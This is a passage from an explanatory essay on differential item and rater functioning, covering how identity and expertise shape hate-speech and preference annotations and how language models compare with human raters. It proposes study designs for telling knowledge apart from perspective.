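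Adding medicine to the model as a second ability should then remove most of the DIF, and Ackerman and Ma report that accounting for all the relevant abilities reduces it. But they also show that DIF can arise between groups with identical abilities if they approach a problem in different ways. For example, a lawyer and an engineer of equal skill might catch different errors in a contract summary because one looks for missing clauses and the other looks for contradictions.

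*Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* calls the second ability a nuisance trait, which makes sense for an exam meant to measure one thing. In a project meant to find out who is good at medicine, that "nuisance" may be the very ability to measure. Cichrová and colleagues sensibly suggest keeping an item if the second trait is part of what the test should measure, and considering removing it if not. By that rule, medical knowledge belongs in a dose calculator, but knowing the British name for a drug probably doesn't.

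Analysts usually compare groups that someone has recorded, such as nationality or job title, but these may not be the groups that judge differently. Wallin and Huang review mixture models, which infer hidden groups from the answers. Such a model might separate annotators who know pharmacology from those who don't, whatever their job titles. The results don't show what the members of each group have in common, and a better fit with two groups doesn't prove DIF, because a single group whose abilities don't follow a bell curve can produce the same improvement.

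### From items to raters

Differential rater functioning (DRF) applies the same idea to people who give scores. A rater shows DRF if their severity changes with the kind of material. For instance, an examiner might be stricter with essays on politics than with equally good essays on sport. The many-facet Rasch model gives each rater one severity for everything, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* notes may be unrealistic.

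A constant severity cancels out when one rater compares two responses. With DRF, it cancels only if both responses are the same kind of material. If F_A and F_B are the rater's severities towards material like A and material like B, the difference between the two impressions is:

(S_A − S_B) − (F_A − F_B)

A rater who is stricter on medicine than on code will still compare two medical answers fairly, because the same severity applies to both (F_A = F_B). Severity biases the rater's choices only when it depends on something that differs between the two answers. For example, if two answers are equally good but only one uses bullet points, a rater who is 0.7 logits harsher on bullet points will choose the bulleted answer only 33% of the time.

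For a project that collects comparisons, DRF is therefore mostly harmless between domains but not between styles or viewpoints, and it doesn't measure skill in either case.

### Annotators and the targets of hate speech

The most detailed study of DRF among annotators concerns hate speech. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto et al., 2022) used about 50,000 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter, rated by about 10,000 annotators. For each comment, annotators answered ten questions, such as whether it was insulting, dehumanising or violent, and recorded which groups it targeted. They could also give their own race, gender, politics and other characteristics.

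Sachdeva and colleagues wanted to know whether people rate comments about their own racial group differently. In their model, a severe annotator is one who needs a more hateful comment before giving a high rating. They call the opposite tendency sensitivity, and avoid the word "bias" because it would imply that a correct rating exists. They measured it in three ways:

- **Separated measurements.** They fitted the many-facet model once to comments targeting Black people and once to comments targeting white people. Subtracting an annotator's severity on the first set from their severity on the second gives the annotator's "lean". A positive lean means greater sensitivity to comments targeting Black people.
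- **Individual interactions.** They fitted one model to both sets and added a term β_jm, which adjusts the severity of annotator j for comments targeting group m.
- **Group interactions.** They replaced β_jm with a term μ_lm, shared by all annotators of racial group l who rate comments targeting group m.

The first method used 19,686 annotations of comments targeting Black people and 7,333 of comments targeting white people, and 4,276 annotators had rated both kinds.

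| | Median lean | Odds of a higher rating when the target is Black rather than white |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators | 0.35 | multiplied by 1.42 |
| White annotators | −0.03 | multiplied by 0.97 |

An odds ratio of 1.42 would raise a 50% chance of giving the next higher rating to 59%. The difference between the medians was statistically significant, but both groups varied widely and included people who leaned either way. An annotator's race would therefore be a poor predictor of how that person rates. Leans also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not detectably by income or education.

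White annotators' lean of −0.03 doesn't show that they treat the two kinds of comment alike. Severities have no natural zero point, so the zero point of the lean is a convention too. If each fit sets the average severity to zero, as is common, the largest group of annotators will have a lean near zero almost automatically. The gap of 0.38 between the two groups doesn't depend on this convention. But because the anchor problem applies to raters as well as items, this method could not detect it if all annotators took comments about Black people less seriously than they should.

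The individual interactions correlated fairly well with the leans (0.77), but most didn't differ significantly from zero. Their lack of significance is only weak evidence that most annotators treat the two kinds of comment alike, because the 4,276 annotators can have rated only about six of these comments each, on average. That is too few to measure one person's severity on two kinds of material. For the same reason, part of the wide spread in the leans must be estimation error. Among the annotators whose interactions were significant (p < 0.10), white annotators were considerably less sensitive than Black annotators to comments targeting Black people, and the reverse held for comments targeting white people. Some interactions would reach significance by chance, but chance wouldn't make the two groups differ in opposite directions.

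The analysis of group interactions used 55,603 annotations and eight racial categories, which gives 64 combinations of annotator and target group. Most groups were more sensitive to comments about themselves, and this effect was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators. Latinx annotators were an exception despite a large sample. Most of the other combinations showed small, non-significant effects.

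### What wording drives the difference?

If Black annotators recognised insults that others missed, the gap should vary with the wording. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, looked for this variation in 44,813 annotation records from the same corpus, all for comments targeting people of colour. They represented each comment's meaning as a list of numbers, then used regression to test whether the link between meaning and hate speech scores differed between white annotators and annotators of colour.

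It did, but only slightly. The differences between the groups explained about 1.9% of the variation left over after accounting for the meaning that both groups responded to and for a small difference in their average scores. The two groups mostly agreed on what makes a comment hateful.

The details are only tentative evidence of inside knowledge. White annotators' scores depended more on explicit signals, such as words for attacks and disease, while the scores of annotators of colour depended more on material that needs context, including Spanish-language disputes within a community. When Ostrowicki and Plisiecki repeated the analysis with another set of word vectors, the overall difference remained but the groups of words changed substantially, so they recommend treating the word groups as hypotheses. The analysis also treats all records as independent, although the same people and comments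 appear many times, so the test statistics probably overstate the evidence for the difference.

### The same questions put to language models

*Rating the Raters* gave the same ten questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. It placed the models on a scale fixed by the human ratings. On that scale, all nine were more likely than the median human to rate comments as hateful.

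A single severity for each model was again too simple, since 30 of the 90 interactions between a model and a question were significant. All nine models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity predicted, but they were generally less likely to label a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. A reading of the largest disagreements suggests that the models interpreted the questions about extreme content more literally than people did.

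In another test, reversing the order of the questions made most models more severe, though the change was significant only for the four least capable. For GPT-OSS 120B, it cut the odds of each higher rating by 46%. A rater's severity can therefore depend on question order, which has nothing to do with knowledge or values.

The analysis of comment targets used 5,990 comments about 14 groups. Of the 126 interactions between a model and a target, 82 were significant. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than expected, and most rated comments about gay people as hateful less readily. The less capable models had lower thresholds for hate in comments about Black people, while the more capable ones generally had higher ones.

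Each language model rated up to 5,990 comments and each person only a handful, so the models' terms could reach significance at a much smaller size than the human terms. Most of the individual human terms were not significant, but this doesn't show that models are more inconsistent across targets than people. To test that, we would need to compare the sizes of the effects and allow for their margins of error.

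The results also depend on the human scale used as the anchor. When nine models from different companies all depart from it in the same direction on comments about Muslims, the models may share a tendency from their training, or the human annotators may have underrated how hateful those comments are. The interactions would look the same in either case.

### Rater pools chosen by identity

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited three pools of annotators by identity and had them all rate the same 25,500 news comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ and one was a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave every comment five ratings, for a total of 382,500. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned neither. All raters had first scored at least 75% on a screening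 test, so carelessness is unlikely to explain differences between the pools.

The average differences were small. This table shows the control pool's odds of giving a higher rating, divided by those of each specialised pool:

| Rating | Control vs African American pool | Control vs LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.99 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| Identity attack | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Insult | 1.07 | 0.93 |
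| Threat | 0.71 | 0.82 |

An average can be near 1 even when there are disagreements in both directions, and Goyal and colleagues found many. On about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average toxicity score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly. Where the disagreement was large, the control pool called more comments toxic than the specialised pools did. A single severity for each pool would not capture how these differences vary from comment to comment.

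Some of the disagreement must be noise, because each average rests on only five ratings. If ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of one point, two random groups of five would differ by at least a point on about 11% of comments. The link with identity is harder to dismiss as noise, although comments that mention identity may divide all raters more. Because Goyal and colleagues published all the individual ratings, another researcher could settle this by shuffling them among the three pools and counting how often large gaps appear by chance.

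Goyal and colleagues treat identity and lived experience as "a proxy for expertise". That may be right, but it is an assumption of the design. The three pools disagreed, and the ratings don't show which pool was best at recognising toxic comments.

Groups can also differ in consistency. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) had 170 people answer detailed questions about one hateful and one harmless post. Younger and older people did not differ detectably in how their answers related to the underlying judgments, which is where DIF would appear, but only in the amount of unexplained variation in their answers. Sang and Stanton conclude that the age groups hold different beliefs about such content, but a difference in variation is weak evidence for this, particularly with only 27 people in the older group.

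### Knowledge or perspective?

These studies show that giving each rater a single severity is too simple. Both people and language models rate some kinds of material more strictly than others, and among people the pattern is related to who they are. But an interaction term can't show whether these differences come from knowledge or perspective.

A Black annotator may rate a comment as more hateful because they recognise a coded insult that a white annotator missed. In that case, the white annotator would have made an error. Alternatively, both may understand the comment and disagree about how hateful it is. A lean of 0.35 fits either explanation. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend interventions to make majority annotators as sensitive as minority ones, arguing that the majority lacks the relevant lived experience. This assumes that at least part of the gap comes from missing knowledge, which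 their model can't confirm.

The same question applies to professional expertise in preference data, but there appears to be no published DIF analysis of AI preference comparisons that groups annotators by expertise. The nearest work is *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), which divides people who evaluated proposed solutions into those with expertise in both robotics and aerospace, in one of them, or in neither, and compares how consistent preferences are within each group. It does not test for DIF, which would require matching people on ability and checking whether particular kinds of solution were harder for one group to judge.

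A project could run the missing analysis with gold comparisons in several domains. It would match nurses with other annotators who are equally accurate outside medicine, then test whether the nurses do better on medical comparisons. If they did, that would be evidence of medical skill. The test needs an answer key because it could otherwise show only that nurses choose differently, which might reflect a professional preference for cautious advice.

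Comparing ratings of coded insults and reclaimed slurs could help distinguish differences in knowledge from differences in perspective. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that people sometimes use slurs about their own group in a friendly way, which outsiders may mistake for hate speech. Annotators with inside knowledge should therefore rate coded insults higher than outsiders do, but reclaimed slurs lower. Annotators who are merely more sensitive should rate both higher. The researchers would need to establish each commenter's identity and intent independently, which is difficult when comments are anonymous.

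A more direct test would be to show a randomly chosen half of the annotators a note explaining the relevant facts, such as what a coded phrase means or that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug. If the gap between the groups disappeared among those who saw the note, missing knowledge probably caused it, and the project could fix it by showing everyone the note. If the gap remained, a difference in perspective would be more likely, although a short note can't convey everything a person learns from being the target of such comments.
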